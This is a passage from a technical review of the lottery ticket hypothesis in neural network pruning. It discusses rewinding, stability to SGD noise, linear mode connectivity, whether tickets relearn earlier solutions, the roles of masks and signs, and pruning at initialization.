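So far, this is only a correlation between stability and success. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene, Li and Moens, 2021) changed stability directly by increasing the batch size, the number of examples used to compute each training step. Larger batches average out more of the randomness, and when every batch contains the whole dataset, the order of the data makes no difference.

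Maene and colleagues ran 25 rounds of IMP on ResNet-20, resetting the surviving weights to their initial values each time. At the standard batch size of 128, the subnetworks did no better than reinitialized ones, as before. At 1,024 and 2,048, the subnetworks clearly did better than reinitialized ones, and the barriers between copies trained with different noise shrank. A long warmup made the most difference at a batch size of 512, where the results were borderline. They also tested the reverse on Conv-4, which is normally stable from initialization. Small batches and strong weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero) made it unstable, and IMP stopped finding tickets in it.

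On this evidence, whether IMP succeeds depends on the training procedure as well as the network. The same ResNet-20 seems to contain winning tickets under one procedure and none under another. Maene and colleagues suspect that stability helps because it lets the subnetwork return to the solution it was pruned from.

Maene and colleagues say in their abstract that large networks can be reset entirely to initialization, but their experiments don't establish this. ResNet-20 is a very small network. For ResNet-50, a full test would have taken over 350 days on their hardware, so they lowered the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.1 and pruned once. The accuracy gap between the dense network and the subnetwork narrowed from 2.4 points to 2.0, but the dense network's own accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.1%. The subnetwork was still less accurate than the dense network, so they did not find a winning ticket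 at initialization for ResNet-50. They acknowledge that even on the smaller networks, their large-batch results are worse than those from rewinding.

Paul and colleagues add that the rewinding point has to be late enough for the subnetwork to tolerate SGD noise and also the shift in its starting point that each round of pruning causes. To test this, they moved the starting point by the same distance in a random direction. At rewinding points where IMP worked (step 2,000 for ResNet-20 and step 5,000 for ResNet-50), training still ended in a linearly connected solution. Rewinding ResNet-20 to step 250 or ResNet-50 to step 1,250 was too early, and the subnetworks from successive rounds were neither accurate nor linearly connected.

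### Rewinding only the learning rate

Rewinding changes two things at once. It restores old weights, and it also restores the high learning rate that went with them, since the learning rate normally falls as training goes on. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, separated the two. They compared three ways of retraining a pruned network for t epochs:

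| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | final trained values | stays at its last, low value |
| Weight rewinding | values from t epochs before the end | repeats the last t epochs of the schedule |
| Learning-rate rewinding | final trained values | repeats the last t epochs of the schedule |

The experiments used residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a translation network with 165 million weights. Weight rewinding beat fine-tuning across a wide range of rewinding points, but lost its advantage when the weights were rewound to the start of training. Learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding in every case. ResNet-50 pruned with learning-rate rewinding kept its full accuracy with 16.8% of its weights remaining. Reaching that level takes eight rounds of pruning and, including the first training run, 810 epochs of training instead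 of the usual 90.

For compression, then, the early weights aren't needed, and much of the benefit of rewinding seems to come from the return to a high learning rate. Paul and colleagues suggest that this works because of how retraining changes the weights that remain after each round of pruning removes the smallest ones. Retraining with either kind of rewinding spreads the remaining weights out again, so some become small and the next round can remove them with little harm to accuracy. Fine-tuning produces fewer new small weights, so the next round has to remove larger ones. Gadhikar and Burkholz, in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, point to another advantage of learning-rate rewinding, its ability to flip the signs of weights early in training.

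Learning-rate rewinding is weaker evidence about lottery tickets, though, because it never returns the weights to earlier values. *Reproducibility Study* (2021), a replication of Renda and colleagues' experiments, describes it as weight rewinding to the end of training, followed by another full training run. By the last round, the surviving weights have been through several complete runs. Their success shows that a sparse network can hold a good solution, which was already clear from ordinary pruning. Weight rewinding tests the hypothesis itself, which is that a sparse network can reach a good solution from an early starting point.

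### Transformers

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. Rewinding also helps in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, though it is less clear that the rewinding point matters there. In *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020) pruned a transformer with 60 million weights that translates English into German. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

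| Weights remaining | Reset to initialization | Rewound to 5% of training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.2 | 26.9 |
| 50% | 25.4 | 26.6 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 24.8 |

The dense network scored 26.8. The rewound subnetworks stayed close to that score down to about 40% of weights remaining, while those reset to initialization fell behind after only a little pruning.

Brix and colleagues got similar results when they rewound to other points, including the end of training, which resets only the learning-rate schedule. This agrees with Renda and colleagues' finding that a subnetwork can perform just as well without its early weights. Brix and colleagues also departed from the standard procedure by taking the saved weights from the most recent sparse run instead of the first dense one. The surviving weights gained extra training with every round, so the rewound subnetworks started from weights that had received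 rather more than 5% of training.

*Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) rewound a similar translation model to the weights the dense model had after 1,000 updates. This improved the subnetworks significantly, but pruning in many small rounds instead of one large one improved them more. Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 in a single round to save compute, so part of its 2.4-point deficit may also come from pruning it all at once.

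Not every large model needs rewinding. *Playing Lottery Tickets in Style Transfer Models* (2022) tested two networks that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. Their subnetworks did about equally well whether their weights were reset to initialization or to any of four later points, up to 40% of the way through training. IMP reduced one of the networks to 10.8% of its weights from each of these starting points.

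### How sensitive is early training?

Recent work has mostly examined early stability in dense, unpruned networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed SGD noise altogether. They trained a network for some time, copied it, and altered one copy slightly. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, so any difference at the end had to come from the alteration.

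In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at initialization was enough to produce a barrier between the two copies. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and after the halfway point only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. The network became less sensitive even while the learning rate was rising during warmup, so the drop in sensitivity doesn't depend on the learning rate falling.

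The two copies probably compute different things, rather than the same thing with their units in a different order, as in the two-unit example above. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units of the two copies before mixing them, and the barriers didn't shrink, though a better way of matching might still remove them.

Longer warmup, larger batches and wider layers all made the network less sensitive, as Maene and colleagues' results would predict. But even a wide network with ten times the usual warmup still had barriers when Kwok and colleagues altered it at initialization. This doesn't directly contradict Maene and colleagues, who used larger batches and tested IMP subnetworks, which tend to become stable earlier than dense networks.

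In language models, stability doesn't always increase with training. Kwok and colleagues took BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text, at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million training steps, and trained each version further on narrower language tasks. On two of these tasks, the version with the most prior training was the least stable. They saw a similar pattern in OLMo, a larger language model, when they trained it further on mathematics problems. A later rewinding point may therefore not always be safer, though these experiments didn't involve pruning.

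*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the copying experiment on ResNet-110, a much deeper network, with CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. Linear mode connectivity again appeared early. The paper also measured curvature, or how sharply the loss rises on either side of the path. For copies made later in training, the loss along the path was nearly level, but the curvature still varied. Two copies described as being in "the same region" can therefore have narrow stretches between them that noisy training would tend to avoid, even if the path passes the error test.

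The main directions in which each layer transforms its input may be what settles during this early period. These directions are the top singular vectors of the layer's weight matrix. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that linearly connected networks largely share them. Random changes early in training, before the directions had settled, destroyed both this agreement and the linear connectivity. If two networks share these directions, mixing their weights would preserve them and blur only the minor ones. This explanation is still speculative, since the random changes could have destroyed the agreement and the connectivity separately.

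### A ticket in a slightly trained network

The rewinding experiments support a revised hypothesis. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, states it. Under this hypothesis, if the dense network reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, there is an early step k, much smaller than T*, and a sparse mask m for which the subnetwork m ⊙ θₖ reaches at least a* in at most T* − k further steps.

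The original hypothesis is the special case k = 0. Frankle and Carbin used "winning ticket" to mean a subnetwork that had won a lottery at initialization. In later work with Dziugaite and Roy, they called rewound subnetworks "matching subnetworks" instead. Many other researchers, including Paul and colleagues, still call them winning tickets, so readers can easily mistake a result about slightly trained networks for one about random networks.

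Networks learn fastest at the beginning, so one that is "slightly trained" in number of steps can already be fairly accurate. At step 500, where its IMP subnetworks became stable, dense ResNet-20 classified about 70% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 91.7% at the end of training. ResNet-50 reached about 45% by epoch 5 on a task with 1,000 classes, compared with 76% at the end. Both networks' weights were still far from their final values, however. Even at step 2,000, dense ResNet-20 was closer to its initial weights than to its final ones.

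In these settings, the experiments found the ticket in a network that had already learned a good deal from the data. They don't show that the random initial weights contained a lucky subnetwork. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) draws much the same lesson from the rewinding results, even though resetting to initialization works in its own small networks, which learn to evaluate logical formulas. In one run with 25% of weights remaining, the subnetwork reached 96.3% accuracy from its original initial weights, compared with 97.8% for the dense network.

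Two copies of a dense ResNet-50 that start from the same weights reach solutions that aren't linearly connected when only the SGD noise differs. Because both copies start with the same possible tickets, this makes it less plausible that one particular subnetwork is already determined to win at initialization, although a winning ticket could still exist there.

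## Does a winning ticket learn a new solution or relearn an old one?

IMP takes its mask from a network that has already finished training. A subnetwork that trains well under that mask may be finding a new solution or relearning the one the mask came from. If it is relearning, its success is weaker evidence that its initial weights were lucky, because an earlier training run had already found the solution.

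*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) first looked for a general advantage in the tickets' gradients. A small training step with learning rate η lowers the loss L by roughly η‖∇L‖², so a network with a larger gradient should learn faster at first. But tickets had small gradients at initialization, much like sparse networks with fresh random weights, and still learned quickly. Their starting weights may therefore suit one particular solution rather than learning in general.

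### Tickets compared with the network they came from

To test this, Evci and colleagues pruned a network gradually during a single training run. They call the resulting mask and its trained weights the pruned solution. They then trained new subnetworks with the same mask, five from the original network's early weights (the tickets) and five from fresh random weights.

They did this for LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with 5% of weights remaining, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 20% remaining. The LeNet5 tickets started from the original initial weights. The ResNet-50 tickets started from the weights at about epoch 6 of 102, because resetting to initialization doesn't work there.

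After training, the straight-line distance in weight space to the pruned solution was 39.35 for the ResNet-50 tickets and 215.98 for the networks trained from fresh weights. Loss stayed low along the straight line from the tickets to the pruned solution, but there was a barrier of higher loss along the line from the fresh-weight networks. LeNet5 showed the same pattern, and its tickets ended more than three times closer to the pruned solution than its fresh-weight networks did.

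Two networks can be close together and still compute different things, so Evci and colleagues also compared predictions. They added a third group, networks that they had pruned independently, each from its own random start. These are the ImageNet results:

| Networks | Average accuracy | Disagreement with the pruned solution | Accuracy of five combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.73% | 9.4% | 76.27% |
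| Same mask, fresh weights | 71.16% | 20.3% | 74.05% |
| Independently pruned | 75.65% | 16.2% | 77.80% |

The fresh-weight networks are a poor comparison because they are less accurate, and extra errors produce extra disagreement. The independently pruned networks are as accurate as the tickets, but they disagree with the pruned solution on 16% of images, compared with 9% for the tickets. They also gain 2.15 percentage points from being combined, while the tickets gain only 0.54 because they mostly make the same mistakes.

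The ResNet-50 tickets still disagreed with the pruned solution on 9.4% of images, so "relearning" doesn't mean reproducing the old network exactly. Much of that difference may be ordinary SGD noise, since the tickets disagreed with one another on 8.9% of images. On MNIST, the tickets disagreed with the pruned solution on only 0.9% of digits, which better supports Evci and colleagues' description of the two as almost identical.

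A shared starting point doesn't explain the similarity by itself. On MNIST, five networks trained with the ticket's mask from a single set of fresh weights disagreed with one another on 3.2% of digits, compared with 0.4% for the five tickets.

Paul and colleagues point out a problem with calling these subnetworks winning tickets. The subnetworks matched the accuracy of the pruned ResNet-50 (75.6%), but not that of the dense network (about 76.8%). Evci and colleagues also didn't rewind the weights between rounds of pruning, which IMP does, though they expect that rewinding would make the similarity stronger.

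Adnan and colleagues more recently found the same pattern in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 10% of weights remaining. Five tickets made different predictions on 3.5% of images, and combining the tickets raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Five independently pruned networks made different predictions on 9.3% of images, and combining them raised accuracy by 2.2 points.

Adnan and colleagues also trained networks from new weights, with the mask rearranged to fit. Each was nearly two points less accurate than a ticket, but five of them combined reached 91.75%, compared with 91.43% for five combined tickets. The networks trained from new weights disagreed with one another on 10.7% of images, so a mask doesn't determine a solution by itself. The tickets return to the old solution because they have both its mask and the early weights that led to it.

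Tickets found on large image datasets also train well on smaller ones, where the old solution is not the right answer. This seems to count against relearning. Evci and colleagues reply that ordinary trained networks behave the same way, transferring well from large datasets to small ones but less well in reverse. If a ticket is biased towards a solution with generally useful features, it should transfer well too.

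### How the mask leads back

Paul and colleagues explain geometrically how a mask from the end of training can help a network near the beginning. If a network has three weights, each setting of them is a point in three-dimensional space, and deleting the third weight confines the network to the plane where that weight is zero. In general, each mask restricts training to a flat slice of weight space, called an axial subspace, in which all the deleted weights are zero.

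Paul and colleagues define a region around the solution from the previous round of IMP. It contains all the points that have about the same error or less and are connected to that solution by a straight, barrier-free line. Deleting the smallest weights moves the network to the nearest point on the new slice. If the slice crosses the region, it contains at least one sparser solution that is just as good.

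They followed this process in ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. In early rounds, the network was still inside the region after pruning, before any retraining. In later rounds, pruning pushed it out, but rewinding and retraining brought it back in. At the sparsity where IMP failed, the network was still outside after retraining.

Paul and colleagues conclude that a round succeeds exactly when the new slice crosses the old region. The evidence for successful rounds is direct, because the retrained network lies in both. The evidence for failed rounds is weaker, because such a point might exist even though SGD didn't find one.

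This also helps to explain why pruning in one large step works badly. Paul and colleagues treat the region as the bottom of a bowl. If the bowl has curvature λᵢ in direction i, and the error may rise by ε, then the region extends a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in that direction. Suppose pruning moves the network a distance R, and D weights remained before pruning. A randomly oriented slice will probably cross the region if the fraction of weights deleted, f, satisfies

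f < (1/D) Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

The limit is one half if every rᵢ equals R, and it falls to one fifth if pruning moves the network twice as far as the region extends (R = 2rᵢ). Pruning more therefore has two disadvantages, because it leaves a smaller slice and moves the network further away.

The formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Magnitude pruning could delete slightly more weights than the limit, apparently because small weights tend to lie in flat directions, so changing them has little effect on error. The bowl became steeper as the networks became sparser, which lowered the limit from round to round.

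### A chain of solutions

The sparsest ticket may not relearn the dense network's solution, since Paul and colleagues caution that the two solutions need not be linearly connected. In ResNet-50, each successful subnetwork was linearly connected to the next, but an error barrier separated the round 1 subnetwork, with 80% of weights remaining, from the round 10 subnetwork, with about 11%. This can happen when the low-error region is curved, because a straight line between consecutive solutions can stay inside the region while a line between more distant ones passes outside it, where error is higher.

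In ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, a small barrier separated the dense network from the subnetwork produced by the first pruning step. Paul and colleagues attribute this to their rewinding points, at which the dense network wasn't yet stable. The first subnetwork can still match the dense network's accuracy because it is only lightly pruned.

Adnan and colleagues disagree about the dense network. Averaging the weights of two networks often produces units that respond too weakly, because responses that don't line up partly cancel. This effect, called variance collapse, can create a barrier even between similar solutions. After Adnan and colleagues rescaled the averaged network's units to correct for it, the barrier between the dense ResNet-20 and its sparse descendants stayed low as pruning removed up to 90% of the weights.

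The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the rescaled networks no longer lie exactly on the straight line between the two solutions. The correction suggests that the dense and sparse networks have more in common than the raw barrier implies, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Paul and colleagues' barriers remain under the ordinary definition of linear mode connectivity.

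### Does a straight path mean the same mechanism?

Two studies from 2022 tested whether networks on the same side of a barrier solve a task in the same way. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and the random initial weights of a small output layer.

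A model can do well on this task with a shortcut, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The shortcut works for "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat was scared by the dog", but fails if the second sentence is "The dog was scared by the cat". Juneja and colleagues used trick pairs like this to see which models relied on the shortcut.

The models fell into two groups. Loss rose little or not at all along straight paths between models in the same group, but it did rise along paths between the groups, even on ordinary test sentences. Models in the smaller group behaved as if word order didn't matter. Those in the larger group were sensitive to grammar but tended to use a different shortcut, answering yes whenever the second sentence was a grammatical part of the first. Models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it as training continued.

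Models trained on a second task, recognizing paraphrased questions, divided into similar groups. The groups don't match strategies perfectly, because models near the boundary behaved somewhat like the other group, and the two groups also differed in their results on ordinary sentences. Juneja and colleagues tried matching up the units of different models, as Adnan and colleagues did, and found that the units were already aligned, so the barriers probably weren't caused by the same units appearing in a different order.

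In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that revealed the class. Some networks learned to use this shortcut, while others trained without boxes and had to use the picture. The straight path between the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, even after their units were matched, but a curved path of low loss connected them.

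Lubana and colleagues say that two networks use similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact. For example, moving a box in the image doesn't harm a network that ignores the box. They conjecture that two good solutions must use different mechanisms if the loss rises along the straight line between their weights, however the units are reordered. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks.

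In one experiment, researchers trained networks on images with boxes and then continued training them on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the network from before this further training and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two and the network stopped relying on the box.

They also designed a training method to create a barrier. In tests where the box indicated one class and the picture showed another, a network retrained in the ordinary way at a small learning rate still chose the class the box indicated 90% of the time. With the new method, this fell to 9%, about the rate expected from guessing. But the method also trains the network directly to ignore the box, so the drop can't be attributed to the barrier alone.

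Both studies concern what a barrier implies, and it is much less safe to infer from the absence of a barrier that two networks use the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues say that networks with different mechanisms can be linearly connected, and give linear models as an example. Suppose the output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data x₁ and x₂ always equal the correct answer. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the data perfectly, but the first solution uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂. Every point on the straight line between them, such as (0.5, 0.5), also has zero error. Yet changing x₂ alone would change the second solution's output and not the first's.

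The straight paths that Evci and colleagues and Paul and colleagues found are therefore consistent with a shared mechanism but don't establish one. Agreement on ordinary test images isn't enough either, since a network that relies on the box and one that relies on the picture can give the same answer. A better test would be to alter the images and check whether the ticket and its predecessor fail on the same ones. This would still only compare which input features they use, and two networks can use the same features through different internal parts.

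### Does training select a ready-made subnetwork?

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized part of the dense network. People often repeat a stronger version, in which some subnetwork is already fairly good at the task and training strengthens it while suppressing the rest. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a forum post by Alex Flint, makes a point close to John Wentworth's objection that pruning is itself optimization. Each unit in the dense network combines the contributions of exponentially many subnetworks, so a subnetwork may perform well alone even if no unit in the dense network produces that subnetwork's output.

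If a ReLU unit's three incoming connections contribute 2, −3 and 0.5 on some input, their sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. A subnetwork with only the first connection would output 2. If 2 is the right value, the dense network contains a good subnetwork but doesn't compute its output. SGD also can't adjust the three weights on this input, because a ReLU unit passes back no gradient when its sum is negative.

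This doesn't rule out selection, since training on other inputs might weaken the second connection until the first dominates. Flint doesn't present it as a refutation, and thinks the success of supermasks gives the stronger form some support. But "fairly good" may then mean better than guessing and worse than a simple linear classifier, which leaves the subnetwork a great deal to learn.

The distances in Evci and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. At initialization, the LeNet5 tickets were 13.61 from the pruned solution, compared with 17.46 for fresh weights. The tickets started about 22% closer but still had most of the distance to cover.

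Relearning also removes much of the reason to believe the conjecture that large networks train well because they contain lucky subnetworks. We would expect isolated tickets to work if the conjecture were true, but also if the dense network had built its solution gradually from all its weights and pruning had then found a sparse version that the early weights could reach again.

Wentworth's alternative drops subnetworks altogether. In this version, the "tickets" are all the functions that the network could compute if its output changed in a straight line as its weights moved away from their initial values:

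f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Training then selects a change Δθ that fits the data. Flint found it unclear how this set of functions divides into tickets. Wentworth's version also conflicts with the instability experiments. If the approximation held throughout training, averaging the weights of two trained copies would average their outputs, so two accurate copies should give a reasonably accurate average. For dense networks larger than Lenet, Frankle and colleagues found that the average of two copies trained from the same initial weights was no better than guessing, so the approximation can't describe all of training in those networks.

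The best evidence for some kind of selection comes from Bebchuk and Shavit's small networks, which learn logical formulas such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)", where each bracket is a clause. A hidden unit can detect a clause if it responds positively to all four of the clause's inputs, and they could read these responses directly. At initialization, some units were already close to detecting a clause, with perhaps one of the four responses wrong. Training turned some of these near-detectors into working detectors. It weakened others, most often in units that already responded to several other clauses.

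Training here selected a compatible set of partly formed features that it still had to develop, rather than a subnetwork that already worked. Even after the dense network was trained, the surviving weights did not work on their own. In one run, keeping only the largest 25% of the hidden layer's weights, at their trained values, cut accuracy by about 25 points, to 72.5%.

When Bebchuk and Shavit reset those weights and retrained them, the ticket recovered nearly all of its accuracy. It relearned how to detect the same clauses, but many of the detectors ended up on different units than in the dense network. In one case, a detector that was on a crowded unit when retraining began moved to another unit.

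## What does a winning ticket carry: its mask, its signs or its exact weights?

The mask and the early weights together lead a ticket back to its old solution, and each can be broken down further. A mask fixes how many weights each layer keeps and which ones, and a weight has a sign and a size. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues tested which of these matter by changing one step of IMP at a time on four of Frankle and Carbin's small networks: Lenet, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6.

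### Other ways to choose the mask

IMP keeps the weights with the largest final values. Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with eight others, which scored each weight by its initial value, its final value or both, or chose weights at random. One of the eight, magnitude increase, keeps the weights that grew most during training. If one weight shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 and another grows from 0.1 to 0.4, magnitude increase ranks the second weight higher, whereas IMP's rule ranks the first higher.

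Pruning by magnitude increase worked as well as the usual rule, and slightly better on Conv-2 and Conv-4. Two more rules, one favouring weights that moved far and one favouring weights that were large both before and after training, could also match or beat the dense network. A good ticket therefore doesn't depend on one pruning rule. But a weight that grows a lot usually ends up large, so the rules probably keep many of the same weights, and their masks aren't independent solutions.

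### Keeping only the signs

Frankle and Carbin's reinitialization control changed the signs and sizes of the surviving weights together. Zhou and colleagues tried three alternatives: drawing fresh values from the original distribution, shuffling the surviving initial values within each layer, and setting every surviving weight to +α or −α, where α is the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights.

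All three versions did worse than the original ticket when the signs were random. They improved when each weight kept its original sign, and the shuffled and constant versions then did about as well as the original ticket. The constant version keeps only the sign of each initial weight. Zhou and colleagues concluded that training can succeed from almost any initial values with the right signs, but has difficulty moving a weight across zero. If so, a winning ticket depends much less on its exact initial weights than Frankle and Carbin had supposed.

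### Deleting weights as a form of training

Deleting a weight sets it to zero and prevents training from changing it. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues froze the deleted weights at their initial values instead. The resulting network has as many trainable weights as the ticket, but it isn't sparse, because the frozen weights still contribute to its output. It did significantly worse than the ticket, so setting the weights to zero must itself help. The exception may be under the heaviest pruning, where so many zeros may leave too few working connections.

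Zhou and colleagues summed up their explanation as "masking is training", because magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that were already moving towards zero. If training takes a weight from 0.4 to 0.05, IMP sets it to zero, which is much closer to its trained value than 0.4 was. The surviving weights return to their initial values, but the pruned ones complete the change that training began.

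They tested the idea by setting deleted weights to zero only if they had shrunk during training, and freezing the rest at their initial values. The resulting networks matched ordinary tickets under light pruning and beat them under heavy pruning. Accuracy improved further when the surviving weights that had shrunk also started at zero but were still trained. In one control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen deleted weights gave lower accuracy. In another, zeroing the deleted weights that had grown was worse than freezing every deleted weight at its initial value.

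A winning ticket at initialization depends on the dense network's training as well as on the initial weights. The positions of its zeros reflect part of what the dense network learned, which is also why a mask alone can raise an untrained network's accuracy above chance.

### Signs in a larger network

The sign result came from small networks that work when reset to initialization. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, tested it on ResNet-20, whose subnetworks need rewinding to about step 500. They took the signs of the surviving weights from one point in training and the sizes from another:

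| Signs from | Sizes from | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| step 500 | step 500 | matches the dense network with 16.8% of weights remaining |
| step 500 | initialization, or a fresh random draw | no better than resetting to initialization |
| initialization | step 500 | clearly better than resetting to initialization, but short of full rewinding |

So the right signs weren't enough, and the sizes mattered more. Part of the difference may be that the last combination is closer to the step-500 weights. The standard deviation of its changes to them is 0.033, compared with 0.042 for the combination that keeps the signs. At step 2,000, the two combinations did about equally well, and both did worse than the complete weights. Only 9% of signs changed between steps 500 and 2,000, so Frankle and colleagues infer that those few changes were important.

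The exact values don't seem to be necessary either. At step 500, the subnetworks tolerated random noise of half to one standard deviation of the initial weights before they lost the benefit of rewinding. At step 2,000, they tolerated more. But shuffling the weights within each layer, which preserves their distribution, removed the benefit completely at both steps. Shuffling only weights of the same sign within each convolutional filter did much less harm, although it also changed the weights less.

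Accuracy generally fell as the disturbance grew, with a correlation of about −0.7 at both points, but the combinations of signs and sizes fitted this trend poorly. Some small changes do far more damage than noise of the same size, so the early steps must create relationships among the weights that neither their signs nor their distribution captures.

More than one set of early weights can support a good subnetwork. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 to recognize how far an image had been rotated, a task that needs no class labels, and then looked for subnetworks starting from the resulting weights. This pretraining could roughly replace the early steps of ordinary training, though it took about 32 times as long. Pretraining on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no benefit.

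Results on ResNet-20 show that signs are not always sufficient, but sparse networks may still have trouble changing them. If they could change signs easily, the early sign flips that Gadhikar and Burkholz credit to learning-rate rewinding would help little.

### Shuffling the mask within layers

We can test the mask in a similar way, by shuffling it within each layer. For example, a layer's mask of (1, 0, 0, 1) might become (0, 1, 0, 1), which still keeps half of the layer's weights, but a different half. If the shuffled network trains just as well, the only useful information in the mask was how much of each layer to keep.

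Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, applied this test to four methods that choose a mask before any training, which is much cheaper than IMP:

- Magnitude pruning at initialization deletes the smallest random weights.
- SNIP deletes the weights with the lowest |w · ∂L/∂w|, an estimate of how much the loss would change without them.
- SynFlow uses no data, and scores each weight by the strength of the paths that run through it from input to output.
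- GraSP tries to keep the gradient large after pruning, so that the network learns quickly.

Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020) introduced GraSP in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*. They argued that trying to preserve the loss, as SNIP does, makes little sense at initialization, when the loss is no better than chance. SNIP can also cut off the flow of information through the network, and when only 1% of weights were kept, it tended to remove nearly all of one layer. GraSP scores each weight as −w · (Hg), where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the weights affect one another's gradients. It deletes the weights with the highest scores, because removing them should reduce the gradient least or even increase it.

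Frankle and colleagues found that it didn't matter which weights were kept within each layer, even though each of the last three methods has a rationale for its choice. For all four methods, either shuffling the mask within layers or drawing fresh weights left accuracy the same or improved it. The same changes lowered accuracy for magnitude pruning after training. With GraSP, keeping the weights it ranked worst also gave the same accuracy as keeping those it ranked best. This counts against GraSP's gradient-based explanation, as does Evci and colleagues' finding that working tickets can have small gradients at initialization.

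The way we draw the initial weights can produce useful pruning proportions across layers. Standard initialization sets the spread of each layer's weights according to how many connections its units have, so a single magnitude cutoff removes a larger share of some layers than of others. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning at initialization did no better than random pruning.

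SynFlow's choice of which connections to delete could even hurt accuracy. Deleting one of a unit's connections leaves fewer paths through the others, so SynFlow becomes more likely to delete those too. On VGG-16 it removed 52% of channels (the units of a convolutional layer) entirely. Shuffling the mask reduced this to zero, and in two residual networks shuffling improved accuracy under extreme pruning.

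These failures are specific to pruning at initialization. When the researchers trained the networks for a while before pruning, SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning became more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling, but they improved slowly. On ResNet-20, magnitude pruning needed 25,000 steps of training to match a subnetwork that combined a mask from the end of training with weights from step 1,000. The weights at step 1,000 were good enough to train from, but their magnitudes were not yet a good guide to which ones to keep.

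### When only the proportions matter

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, extended the test to lottery tickets reset to initialization. They used VGG-19 and a widened ResNet-32 at the standard learning rate. Shuffling the masks within layers did not lower the accuracy of these tickets or of subnetworks from SNIP and GraSP. Choosing the mask using images with scrambled pixels and random labels did not lower accuracy either, as long as they trained the resulting subnetwork on real data. Pruning over many rounds gave similar results, except that the corrupted data lowered accuracy on VGG-19.

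If only the proportions matter, a formula should be able to replace the search. For a residual network with L layers, Su and colleagues made the share of weights kept in layer l proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), so that early layers keep the most, and chose the weights within each layer at random. They fixed the final layer's share at 30%. These are their ResNet-32 results on CIFAR-10 after a single round of pruning (test accuracy in %, compared with 94.6 for the dense network):

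| Mask and starting weights | 10% remaining | 5% remaining | 2% remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask, nearly equal shares per layer, initial weights | 91.8 | 90.1 | 86.5 |
| Random mask, shares from the formula, initial weights | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Magnitude mask, initial weights | 92.6 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Magnitude mask, learning-rate rewinding | 94.1 | 93.0 | 90.8 |

The random mask with proportions from a formula did at least as well as a mask that took a full training run to find. However, none of the ResNet-32 subnetworks that started from initial weights is a winning ticket, since even the best is 1.6 points below the dense network. VGG-19 with 10% of its weights remaining did match its dense network, but so did the random mask, so matching didn't require a well-chosen mask. These experiments cover only cases where IMP failed or the task was too easy to test it, so they don't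 show that a true winning ticket is only a set of proportions. In Frankle and Carbin's small networks, where tickets at initialization do work, replacing the initial weights with fresh ones lowered accuracy.

Learning-rate rewinding gave a different result. When Su and colleagues kept its mask but shuffled the surviving trained weights within each layer, the accuracy of a ResNet-32 with 10% of its weights remaining fell from 94.1% to 92.4%, about what it reached from its initial weights. Choosing the mask with only half the training data lowered accuracy to 93.0%. The subnetwork's accuracy therefore depended on which trained weight was on each connection and on the data used to find the mask.

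### A specific mask before training

Frankle and colleagues left open whether any method could find a mask at initialization that depends on particular weights. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* reports such a method. It argues that SNIP and similar methods fail partly because they score weights separately, although the effect of deleting one weight depends on which others remain. The new method freezes the weights, gives each a probability of being kept, and adjusts the probabilities together by gradient descent.

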